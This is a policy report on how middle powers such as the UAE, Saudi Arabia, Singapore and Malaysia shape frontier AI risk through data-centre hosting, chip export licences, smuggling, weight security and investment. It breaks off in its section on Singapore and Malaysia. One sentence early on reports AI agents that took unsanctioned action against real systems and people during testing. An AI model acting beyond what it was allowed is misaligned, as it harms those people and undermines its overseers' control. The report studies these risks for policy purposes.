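# How middle powers' hosting, standards and data choices affect frontier AI risk

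## What middle powers are and how they could affect frontier AI risk

In AI policy, a middle power is a state, or a bloc such as the European Union, that is home to none of the companies building the most capable AI models but matters to them as a market, regulator, supplier, investor, or source of land and electricity for data centres. Examples include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Nearly all of the companies are American or Chinese, so a middle power is exposed to models built under another government's law. If one of those models contributes to a disaster, the damage could spread beyond the country that built it. AI policy researchers disagree about how much a middle power can do about that risk.

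### Who counts as a middle power

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a jurisdiction as a middle power if no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations by 30 July 2026. The threshold comes from a Californian law. Such a jurisdiction cannot regulate a model while its abilities are being developed, and it cannot license or tax the developer. It has only whatever leverage its market, regional influence or own rules give it over how the model reaches users.

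Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition of "middle power". Some go by military and economic weight, some by how a state behaves in international bodies, and some by what its own diplomats call it. Writers on AI have used the term for the "most advanced economies" outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues trace that usage to the analyst Anton Leicht, but they dropped the wealth test because it excluded countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. The list used by Chatham House, a London think tank, runs from Singapore (third in the world on one index of national AI capacity) to Vietnam (fifty-eighth). These two countries are unlikely to have the same influence.

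Some cases are also hard to classify. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put neither above the 10²⁶ threshold. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but Schwab and colleagues still include Britain, presumably because the parent company is American. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training runs grow. The research group Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of four to five each year, though its data are sparser after early 2025. At that pace, Mistral could cross 10²⁶ and still be far behind the leaders. It therefore makes more sense to define a frontier model as one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier developer is a company that builds such models, such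 as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### The technical and legal terms

Catastrophic risk means the chance of mass death or of an irreversible loss of human control. A catastrophe could result from people misusing AI (to make a biological weapon, for example), AI systems acting against their operators' intentions, or states coming into conflict over AI. No such catastrophe has happened, but in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. According to Schwab and colleagues, the institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

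Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Data centres use different chips, so analysts measure their compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the power of a single H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI bases this rough conversion on each chip's highest rated speed at one kind of arithmetic, and warns that real performance depends on the job. Laws are instead based on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as a stand-in for its capability. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk".

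Training builds a model, and inference is running the finished model for users. The trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some developers publish their weights. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that researchers got one such "open-weight" model, GLM 5.3, to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Nobody can recall weights once other people have downloaded or stolen them, and every data centre that runs a model for users has to hold a copy of its weights.

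An export control is a government restriction on sending a technology to foreigners, and an export licence is permission to send it. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and other "countries of concern" (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). These rules matter to middle powers because there are few other suppliers. Nvidia's chips make up over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A country that wants a large data centre therefore usually needs American chips and the US government's approval to buy them.

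### Where the compute is, who owns it and who uses it

The latest figures on location, drawn from customs records, are in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which puts 72 percent of the AI compute that has come into use since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, counting the chips China makes for itself. That leaves about 18 percent for everyone else, including Europe, the Gulf, India, Japan, Korea and Southeast Asia. The American share of new compute was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78 percent, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news story on the same data. China's share is larger when measured by number of chips, at about 18 percent, because many of its chips are weak. An older estimate, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gave the United States 75 percent and China 15 percent, but it covered only large AI supercomputers, so comparing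 it with the newer figures doesn't show whose share has grown.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Some of that compute is in other countries, so part of the 18 percent located outside the United States and China is American-owned. The ownership figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leave out chips smuggled into China.

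OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI estimates was 10 to 15 percent of the compute running worldwide. The five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world total. A chip's country of origin also doesn't determine whose models run on it. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a way to spread.

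In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) mapped the AI supply chain by country. They found that Swiss-based companies hold nine positions in it, while activity on Swiss soil accounts for one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with four positions on its territory and one held by its own firms. They argue that a government's options depend partly on whether its country has the companies or the activity, but neither a company's headquarters nor a foreign-owned plant is enough by itself to give the government control.

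Training is even more concentrated. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, a chart of Epoch AI's data up to August 2026. But Poleg assigns each model to the country or countries associated with it, so an American model trained on chips in Abu Dhabi would count as American. Stanford HAI reports a looser count of "notable" models, which include historically significant or much-cited ones. For 2025, it has 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong.

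All these figures describe chips that buyers have acquired or models that exist. Some popular rankings appear to count plans as well, and they give a very different picture. One, from the chart site Voronoi, puts the UAE second in the world with more than 23 million H100-equivalents and Saudi Arabia third with over 7 million. But the entire world had only about 16 to 20 million at the end of 2025. The same ranking credits the UAE with around 188,000 chips, so each would have to equal more than 120 H100s, and no such chip exists. A sister chart from Voronoi gives the top ten countries 79 million between them and cites Epoch AI's dataset, which includes sites that haven't been built yet. When Federal Reserve staff (2026) used that dataset, they charted existing clusters separately from those companies plan to build by 2030. Even a careful count can mix the two. *US dominates world's largest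 AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports about 12 million H100-equivalents across more than 60 very large sites, some running and some still under construction.

### Routes from a state's choice to the risk

Middle powers can affect frontier AI risk most obviously through compute, both how much exists and who can use it. A host country has less influence over the total than it appears to, because one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A new data centre in the Gulf therefore mostly changes where chips go. It adds to the world's total only if electricity, land or money was in short supply, in which case the host does help advance frontier AI. A state can have considerable influence over who gets the chips, sometimes simply by paying too little attention at its border. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6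 billion of exports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz finds this gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips from all sources came to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's total compute.

A host country also affects how well a developer can protect its model weights. If OpenAI serves customers from the Abu Dhabi cluster that is to be the first foreign site of Stargate, its data-centre programme, copies of its weights would be subject to Emirati law and protected by Emirati police. The Emirati government would also have a say in who could enter the site. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* raises the concern that adversaries who want to harm a rival could target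 such sites. Hosts could also reduce risk. If governments ever agree to limit what AI developers do, someone will have to check how the chips are being used, and a host can make that possible by admitting inspectors.

Data rules are a less direct route. Developers train on large amounts of text, images and code, much of it under copyright. Some countries, including Japan, have a text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission. Such exceptions could matter more as good data gets scarce. According to one set of projections in Stanford HAI's report, the supply of human-written text will run out between 2026 and 2032. But the report also describes a small model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matches one nearly ninety times its size on several tests because its makers pruned and curated their data well, so the volume of data may not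 be the limit. Privacy law can also affect which models people can use. The Chinese model DeepSeek faces bans in German app stores over data protection, according to Chatham House, but such a ban only limits what Germans can download and doesn't change the model's weights. Data rules have the weakest connection to catastrophe of all the routes, unless a state aims them at hazardous material, such as data that would help someone design a pathogen.

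States can also put duties on developers or test their models. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on models with systemic risk, whoever made them. Many other governments have instead set up safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Testing lowers the risk if it reveals a danger and somebody then fixes the model or holds it back, but that second step is often missing. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, almost every body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on what it finds, and none of the twenty outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their own models.

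Finally, a middle power can intensify or ease the rivalry between the United States and China. The usual worry is that both sides, fearing they will lose the race, will skimp on safety. Chatham House describes the UAE as having sided with the United States, while Saudi Arabia promotes its own state AI company and still has Huawei supporting government cloud services. Which approach is better for the world depends on how a wider American lead would affect safety, which nobody has settled. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. Hosting American compute helps if a wide lead would give the leader time to be careful, but hurts if Beijing would respond to a widening gap by hurrying. Middle powers also can't be sure which American policy they are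 supporting. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) finds Washington torn between making technology deals with China and strictly enforcing its controls.

### Three questions for judging influence

A state may have a route available without using it. Asking the same three questions of every case helps to find out whether the state has used it.

A state has leverage when it gets a developer, or the developer's government, to do something it would not otherwise have done. Leverage is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires guessing what would have happened anyway.

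A country's AI rule may change a model, or its developer's practice, everywhere or only in that country. When Europe tightened its data-protection law, companies rebuilt their systems to comply and then had no reason to keep a laxer version running elsewhere, but AI may not work that way. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's argument that a developer can sell the identical model in every market and vary only the documentation, giving Europeans thorough documentation and others the bare minimum. They also cite Iradukunda, who argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Which argument holds depends on what a given rule requires. A rule that developers can meet only by changing the weights, or how they test them, will probably have effects abroad, whereas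 the effects of a disclosure rule can stay local. The difference matters greatly for catastrophic risk, because a pandemic that began with help from a model in one country would spread to others that had regulated the model well.

*Does the change affect catastrophic risk?* Many AI rules address other real problems, such as fraud, fake images or authors' pay. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in their sample concern how people use an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm. That delay is tolerable for fraud, but enforcement would be useless after an extinction. A change can also increase the risk, as when a state uses real leverage to obtain more chips and then guards them badly.

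By this standard, a signed agreement is weak evidence. A developer short of electricity and a state with plenty of it would have made a deal anyway, and their contract may contain only what both already wanted, on terms that Washington wrote. The buildings it describes may also never be built. Published laws have a similar weakness. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas of AI governance that Schwab and colleagues looked at, but only 22 percent of those provisions are in binding law. Even a binding law may require no more than developers were already doing. Better evidence would be a developer that delayed a release or accepted a test it had previously refused, or an American licence granted after a refusal, together with some sign that the middle power caused the change. Timing and comparisons with similar countries that asked for nothing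 can help show this.

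## The UAE and Saudi Arabia: hosting data centres on American terms

The UAE is trying to become one of the few places outside the United States where frontier models run on a large scale. In May 2025, during a visit by President Donald Trump, the two countries announced a 5-gigawatt "UAE-US AI Campus" in Abu Dhabi. (Five gigawatts is roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.) The first part of the campus, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI, and its first two buildings were not ready for testing until December 2026. Saudi Arabia made its own chip deals during the same tour, through a new state company, Humain. According to *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026), both countries have much the same motive: they hope computing power can replace some of the money and influence they are starting to lose from oil.

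### What each side gave

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names five partners in the cluster: G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42's subsidiary Khazna is building the site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which follows the construction through satellite images and company statements, says G42 probably owns the chips, with OpenAI as their user. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as promising that American companies would operate the campus's data centres.

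In return for chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States and to cut its AI ties with China, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The promise about China partly repeated the strict terms on which the Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE in 2024. Those terms included G42 cutting its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*.

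The promise to invest may affect frontier AI more than the campus does. The UAE committed to matching investments in American AI data centres and reaffirmed this in July 2026, according to *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls. Where a shortage of money or electricity is holding developers back, Emirati funds speed up building in both countries. Soliman presents this as a benefit to Washington, calling it "an external accelerator". Anyone who thinks frontier AI is already advancing too fast for safety research to keep up would see it as a drawback.

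Washington had its own reasons to make the deal. On 12 May 2025, just before Trump's tour, the administration announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era regulation on exports of AI chips and model weights worldwide, as Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* notes. So the UAE did not have to persuade the American government to sell chips, but it could still influence how many came, who received them and on what conditions.

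### Chips promised and chips licensed

The agreement let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The campus could house up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Just Security. Importing that many would take five years at the agreed rate. Nvidia also announced that it would supply 18,000 chips to Saudi Arabia's Humain.

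The United States was slow to license the chip exports. The first licences for Nvidia chips bound for the UAE, issued in October 2025, excluded G42 and covered only data centres that approved American companies would run (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*). In November 2025 the Commerce Department licensed up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) contrasts this with the much larger numbers in the announcements. The UAE's ambassador in Washington told reporters that the first batch of chips under the agreement arrived in May 2026, a year after Trump's visit.

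The table converts these figures to H100-equivalents, on the assumption that one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips does about two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100.

| | Chips | H100-equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| UAE's reported yearly quota | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |
| G42's share of that quota | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Licensed for G42, November 2025 | up to 35,000 | 88,000 |
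| Nvidia's announced supply to Humain, May 2025 | 18,000 | 45,000 |
| Licensed for Humain, November 2025 | up to 35,000 | 88,000 |

G42's licence therefore covered about a third of its reported yearly share. Humain's licence was for nearly twice as many chips as it had first announced, but it had also planned to open data centres with American chips in early 2026, according to AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf Arab states. That left it very little room for delay.

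Export licences are confidential, so outsiders know the conditions on these chips only in outline. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, and the licences limited how far customers in China could use the chips remotely. That limit matters because a Chinese developer that can rent a chip over the internet doesn't need to smuggle one. The conditions depended on enforcement by an agency that CEPA, a Washington think tank, described as understaffed, underfunded and poorly equipped.

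### The July 2026 exemption

On 10 July 2026, the United States began allowing the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies to receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). The American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list. Other companies can apply to be added, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days. The Commerce Department also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI.

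The rule moved the UAE into a group made up mostly of NATO members and other American allies. According to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), the UAE is the only country in that group outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which states coordinate their controls on sensitive goods. Saudi Arabia isn't in the group, so Humain still needs licences and must meet any conditions Washington attaches to them.

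G42's exemption expires on 6 April 2027, and if G42 and Core42 haven't become American companies by then, they will have to apply again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. The Emirati newspaper story *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (Al Bayan, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors.

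The best evidence of leverage from the Gulf is that G42, which could not get a licence in October 2025, no longer needed one nine months later. The Commerce Department attributed the change to trade, Emirati help in the war against Iran, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed instead to reports that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company. Under either explanation, the UAE was partly responsible for the change. The administration was keen to sell chips and might have relaxed the rules without much prompting, but then it is hard to explain why Saudi Arabia, which had made similar deals on the same tour, did not get the same treatment.

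The UAE used its leverage to get more chips with fewer conditions. In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* that the deals be judged by whether Trump used American leverage to minimise risk. Fifteen months later, they and Leber found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. They also noted that the limits on remote access from China had disappeared, because they existed only in the licences. The Commerce Department's rule keeps some protection. Every end user of the licence-exempt chips must be on the approved list, and the general bans on dangerous uses and users still apply. But a former Commerce official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration, which used to be the occasion for demanding safeguards.

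### How much compute this is

Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of power, will hold about 253,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 1.3 percent of the roughly 20 million that existed worldwide in May 2026.

That percentage is too high because it compares a forecast with a stock that already existed. On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI put the site's working compute at zero. Its estimate of 253,000 assumes that the buildings are full of chips and running, and the latest satellite image on its page is a year older than the update. Meanwhile, other companies kept installing chips elsewhere. If the world's total doubled every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would have reached about 30 million by December 2026, and two full buildings would be about 0.8 percent of it.

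Epoch AI expects the site to reach the full gigawatt in January 2028, with about 2.02 million H100-equivalents and at a cost of about $37.9 billion. If the world total doubled every year, it would have passed 60 million by then, and the site's share would be about 3 percent, compared with 10 percent of the May 2026 total. In October 2025, G42 itself expected to need three years for the full gigawatt, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), and a finish in late 2028 would bring the share below 2 percent. Epoch AI's figures also imply that the later buildings will get about 75 percent more computing per megawatt than the first two, so they depend on chips that G42 would still have to buy.

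The site's share of OpenAI's own compute matters more for leverage over the company. The first two buildings would have added around 15 percent to the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, although its total has presumably grown since. Losing them would hurt OpenAI but not stop its work.

### What a host could do, and why it hasn't

The Emirati government controls the grid, roads, police and courts around Stargate UAE, and could cut off its electricity at any time. OpenAI would have to move users to other data centres and perhaps slow its service. But a blackout would also disrupt Emirati users. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

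If the state seized the hardware, it would gain buildings and equipment worth about $7.6 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate for the first phase. It could do this only once, because the next generation of chips, the spare parts and much of the software would still have to come from the United States. The United States also keeps troops at an air base next to the site. A government could apply milder pressure by demanding cheap computing for itself or access to particular users' data. That would increase its power over its own population but would not make any model safer.

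Inspection would be more useful for reducing catastrophic risk. Emirati officials could enter the buildings, count the chips and measure how much power they draw, which would help to check compliance with any future limit on training. But inspectors couldn't tell from these figures alone which model the chips were running or training. They would need records from OpenAI, which would have to provide them voluntarily or as a condition of operating in the UAE.

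The UAE could also set a safety condition directly, for example by refusing to let OpenAI serve a new model from Abu Dhabi until an independent laboratory had tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons. There is no public sign that the UAE, Saudi Arabia or any other Gulf state has asked for anything similar. OpenAI's announcement, the American rules and Reuters' account of the bargain cover money, chips, ChatGPT and relations with China, but none mentions a test required by the host, a limit on which models may run at the site, or a duty to report dangerous incidents to the Emirati authorities.

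The UAE has held off on binding AI rules because it worries about discouraging investors. The same worry applies to imposing conditions on OpenAI, since other countries would gladly take the data centres. Even if OpenAI accepted a condition on a model, it might run that model elsewhere and serve Emirati users from there. A rule about which models may run in Abu Dhabi would also affect only Abu Dhabi, unlike a rule about how OpenAI tests its models.

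The Gulf's bargaining power also depends on whether it could get enough chips elsewhere, and experts disagree about that. Soliman thinks the Gulf states have workable routes without Washington, including a longer and more complicated one through Beijing. Amos Hochstein, a former American energy envoy, argued in Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) that the United States has never managed to restrict technology, so it should court countries that might otherwise drift towards China. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues instead that China can't make enough good chips, so only the United States can supply the Gulf on a large scale, and it could demand concessions in return. CFR's *Trump's AI Gamble* likewise treats chip design as the one ingredient of frontier AI that America monopolises. The slow licensing of 2025 supports Lawfare's argument,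 because G42 waited for American approval when, on Soliman's view, it could have gone elsewhere.

Washington can also take back much of what it gave. It set the 2027 deadline for G42, and it keeps changing its rules. The Commerce Department finalised another rule on AI exports in November 2026 (Combs, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*). If G42 becomes an American company, the US government will gain more direct authority over the firm that probably owns the chips, and the UAE will have accepted a weaker position as host to keep the chips coming.

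In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would give up some of the state's powers over data centres it hosts. The law would allow "data embassies", data centres on Saudi soil where a foreign country's law applies to the data. In the strongest version, a foreign government would have a site for its own use, with immunities set out in a treaty. This would reassure foreign customers, since Saudi officials could not easily demand their data, but the same immunities could keep out a Saudi safety inspector unless the treaty made an exception.

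### Gulf money in the developers

Gulf governments may also have influence through their investment funds, which own shares in some of the companies that build frontier models. MGX, which G42 and the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala set up in 2024, has invested in xAI and backs the American Stargate project. The Qatar Investment Authority has also invested in xAI. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government services, while funds in the region were reportedly discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

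A shareholder could in principle achieve more than a host. If an investor persuaded OpenAI or xAI to test its models more carefully, users in every country would benefit, whereas a condition on a data centre might apply only there. A fund could use a board seat or voting rights, if it had them, or make its next investment depend on a change. Conditional investment is probably the most realistic option, because a developer that needs tens of billions of dollars can't easily replace a large investor at short notice.

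No public evidence shows that a Gulf fund has used its money to make a developer delay a release, add a test or drop one. Soliman says that such stakes give the Gulf states insight into new technologies and opportunities for collaboration, which fits an investor who wants to learn the business. The funds also spread their investments. MGX has put further money into a data centre near Paris for the French company Mistral, and Leber and colleagues read this as a wish to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems. An investor with stakes in several competing developers might want them all to avoid a disaster, but it might equally want them all to release products sooner. The Gulf funds haven't said publicly which matters more to them.

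### Copies of the weights in Abu Dhabi

To serve users from Abu Dhabi, OpenAI must keep copies of its model weights there. Anyone who stole a copy could train the model to stop refusing to help with, say, a biological weapon. If China stole the weights, it would also gain an American frontier model without paying to develop it, and American developers might respond by rushing their next one.

Moving weights abroad adds risks. An Emirati technician with access to the servers might work for a foreign intelligence service. The Emirati government could order a local company to cooperate, and an American court would have trouble stopping it. G42's history with Chinese firms made its licences contentious in Washington from the start. Leber and colleagues argue that since the July exemption, the US government has had less visibility, legal authority and freedom to act in the Gulf, which may make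 it harder to protect weights from cyber theft.

Supporters of the deals used to answer critics by saying that American companies would run the servers and that the licences would impose security terms. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for building safeguards into such agreements. The argument about licences no longer applies to G42 or the eight exempt American companies, but it still applies to Humain. For now, the American government therefore has firmer legal control over chips in Saudi Arabia than over chips in the UAE, which it treats as the closer ally.

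The argument about American operators is still sound, within limits. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to guard its weights. It can encrypt them in storage, restrict who touches the servers and watch for unusually large data transfers. It could also keep its most capable models at home and run only weaker ones in Abu Dhabi, though its announcement doesn't promise this. Hackers can attack a data centre in Texas from anywhere too, so the extra risk from Abu Dhabi comes mainly from people on the site and from the host state. Good engineering can reduce that risk, but OpenAI's customers and neighbours can't check how much of it OpenAI has done. Under the licences, the Commerce Department could at least ask OpenAI what it has done.

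### Data centres in a war

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf countries that host American forces. In March, Iran's attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Later attacks hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again, according to Leber and colleagues, and the company's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

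In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE by name. It included a purported map of the site and a boast that nothing could escape Iran's view. Two sources told Reuters that the complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and which Iran has also targeted. The public hadn't known the location until then.

The war made the UAE a more valuable partner for Washington, which cited Emirati help as a reason for the July exemption. But it also damaged the Gulf's reputation as a safe place for expensive buildings. Leber and colleagues expect companies to be slow to invest while the fighting continues, and the UAE is in a poor position to make demands of companies that are nervous about investing there.

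In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising the plan for the campus. Four of its sources expected a network of data centres across the country instead of the single 26-square-kilometre site. Officials were also considering underground buildings, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, halls inside mountains in the north and north-east. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details. Reuters couldn't establish how close the authorities were to a final plan.

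Scattering the chips would protect them from missiles, but it could make them harder for outsiders to monitor. Epoch AI's estimates rely partly on satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment, and such images reveal much less about a hall inside a mountain. Anyone verifying an agreed limit on training would need Emirati help to find and enter these sites. The UAE would then be a more important partner in such an agreement, but it could also cheat more easily.

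The first phase went ahead on the original site. In December 2025 Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, had promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026 (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). Khazna announced in December 2026 that construction of the two buildings had ended (Nagraj, *UAE–US AI Campus*, 2026). Its engineers still had to commission them by testing the power, cooling and other equipment before regular use, and Khazna was preparing to start the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

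## Singapore and Malaysia: chip transit and computing rented to Chinese developers

While G42 waited for American licences in 2025, companies in Singapore and Malaysia could usually import the same Nvidia chips without one, and they could do so until 19 November 2026. In the meantime, both countries became useful to Chinese AI developers, who can't freely buy the best American chips. Smugglers sent some chips on to China, while data centre owners in Malaysia rented others to Chinese companies over the internet. Either arrangement can let a developer train a larger model than it could on the chips available at home, and the developer can then release that model worldwide.

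### Chips sent on to China

American export law still applies to a chip after its first sale. Anyone who ships a restricted chip from Malaysia to China without an American licence breaks that law, whatever their nationality. Malaysia has required its own permit for such shipments only since July 2025. Selling such chips inside China is legal, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

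This difference in law may explain why China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China, a gap Juniewicz found in the two countries' customs records. Exporters in Malaysia have good reason to mislabel servers, while importers in China have little. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they intercepted another $12.2 million of mislabelled servers, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

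The gap could also have innocent causes. China might count a server as Malaysian when it only passed through a Malaysian port, and the two customs services might value the same goods differently. Customs codes also don't separate AI servers from ordinary computers. Tom's Hardware had this problem with Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia, which reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier. Some of those machines were presumably for Malaysia's own new data centres. But the $3.2 billion leaves out any shipments that smugglers hid from both customs services, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

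The amount of compute $3.2 billion buys depends on the price per chip. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases includes the value and chip count for many of them, which yields three plausible prices.

| Price per H100-equivalent | Where the price comes from | H100-equivalents for $3.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $17,700 | Manufacturer's price, about half the chips being newer B200s | 180,000 |
| $25,000 | Manufacturer's price, H100-class chips | 128,000 |
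| $50,000 | One black-market order for 2,400 H100s | 64,000 |

The two lower prices are probably closer, since a smuggler has no obvious reason to declare the black-market value, but this is a guess.

Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules, accounted for about 220,000 of these, so Chinese factories made at most about a million. At the manufacturers' prices, the gap in the Malaysian trade records equals at least 13 to 18 percent of that output.

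Epoch AI used a different method to estimate total smuggling by all routes at 660,000 H100-equivalents. It separately estimated how many chips went missing on their way to lawful buyers and how many chips Chinese dealers were selling, then combined the two. The estimate of missing chips depends heavily on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling. Epoch AI based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for rates from 10 to 80 percent.

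Two cases involving Southeast Asia make up almost nine-tenths of the compute on its list. In March 2026 American prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, whom they accuse of running a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in the region. He has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026), and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself. The indictment alleges that most of the servers reached China, but it specifically identifies only $510 million worth that did.

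The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore with servers in Malaysia. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 or so are. Epoch AI's model allows for none having gone to China, and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November 2026 that there was no indication of Megaspeed moving chips out of Malaysia.

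### What the two governments did

Singapore was the first to prosecute, charging three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Fraud is a crime under Singapore's own law, so its courts didn't have to enforce an American export rule. Epoch AI's list puts the two alleged schemes at about 15,600 chips, worth $390 million. Singapore also opened an investigation in 2025 into Megaspeed and several other companies. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 the authorities complained that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the Americans. In the same month, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers.

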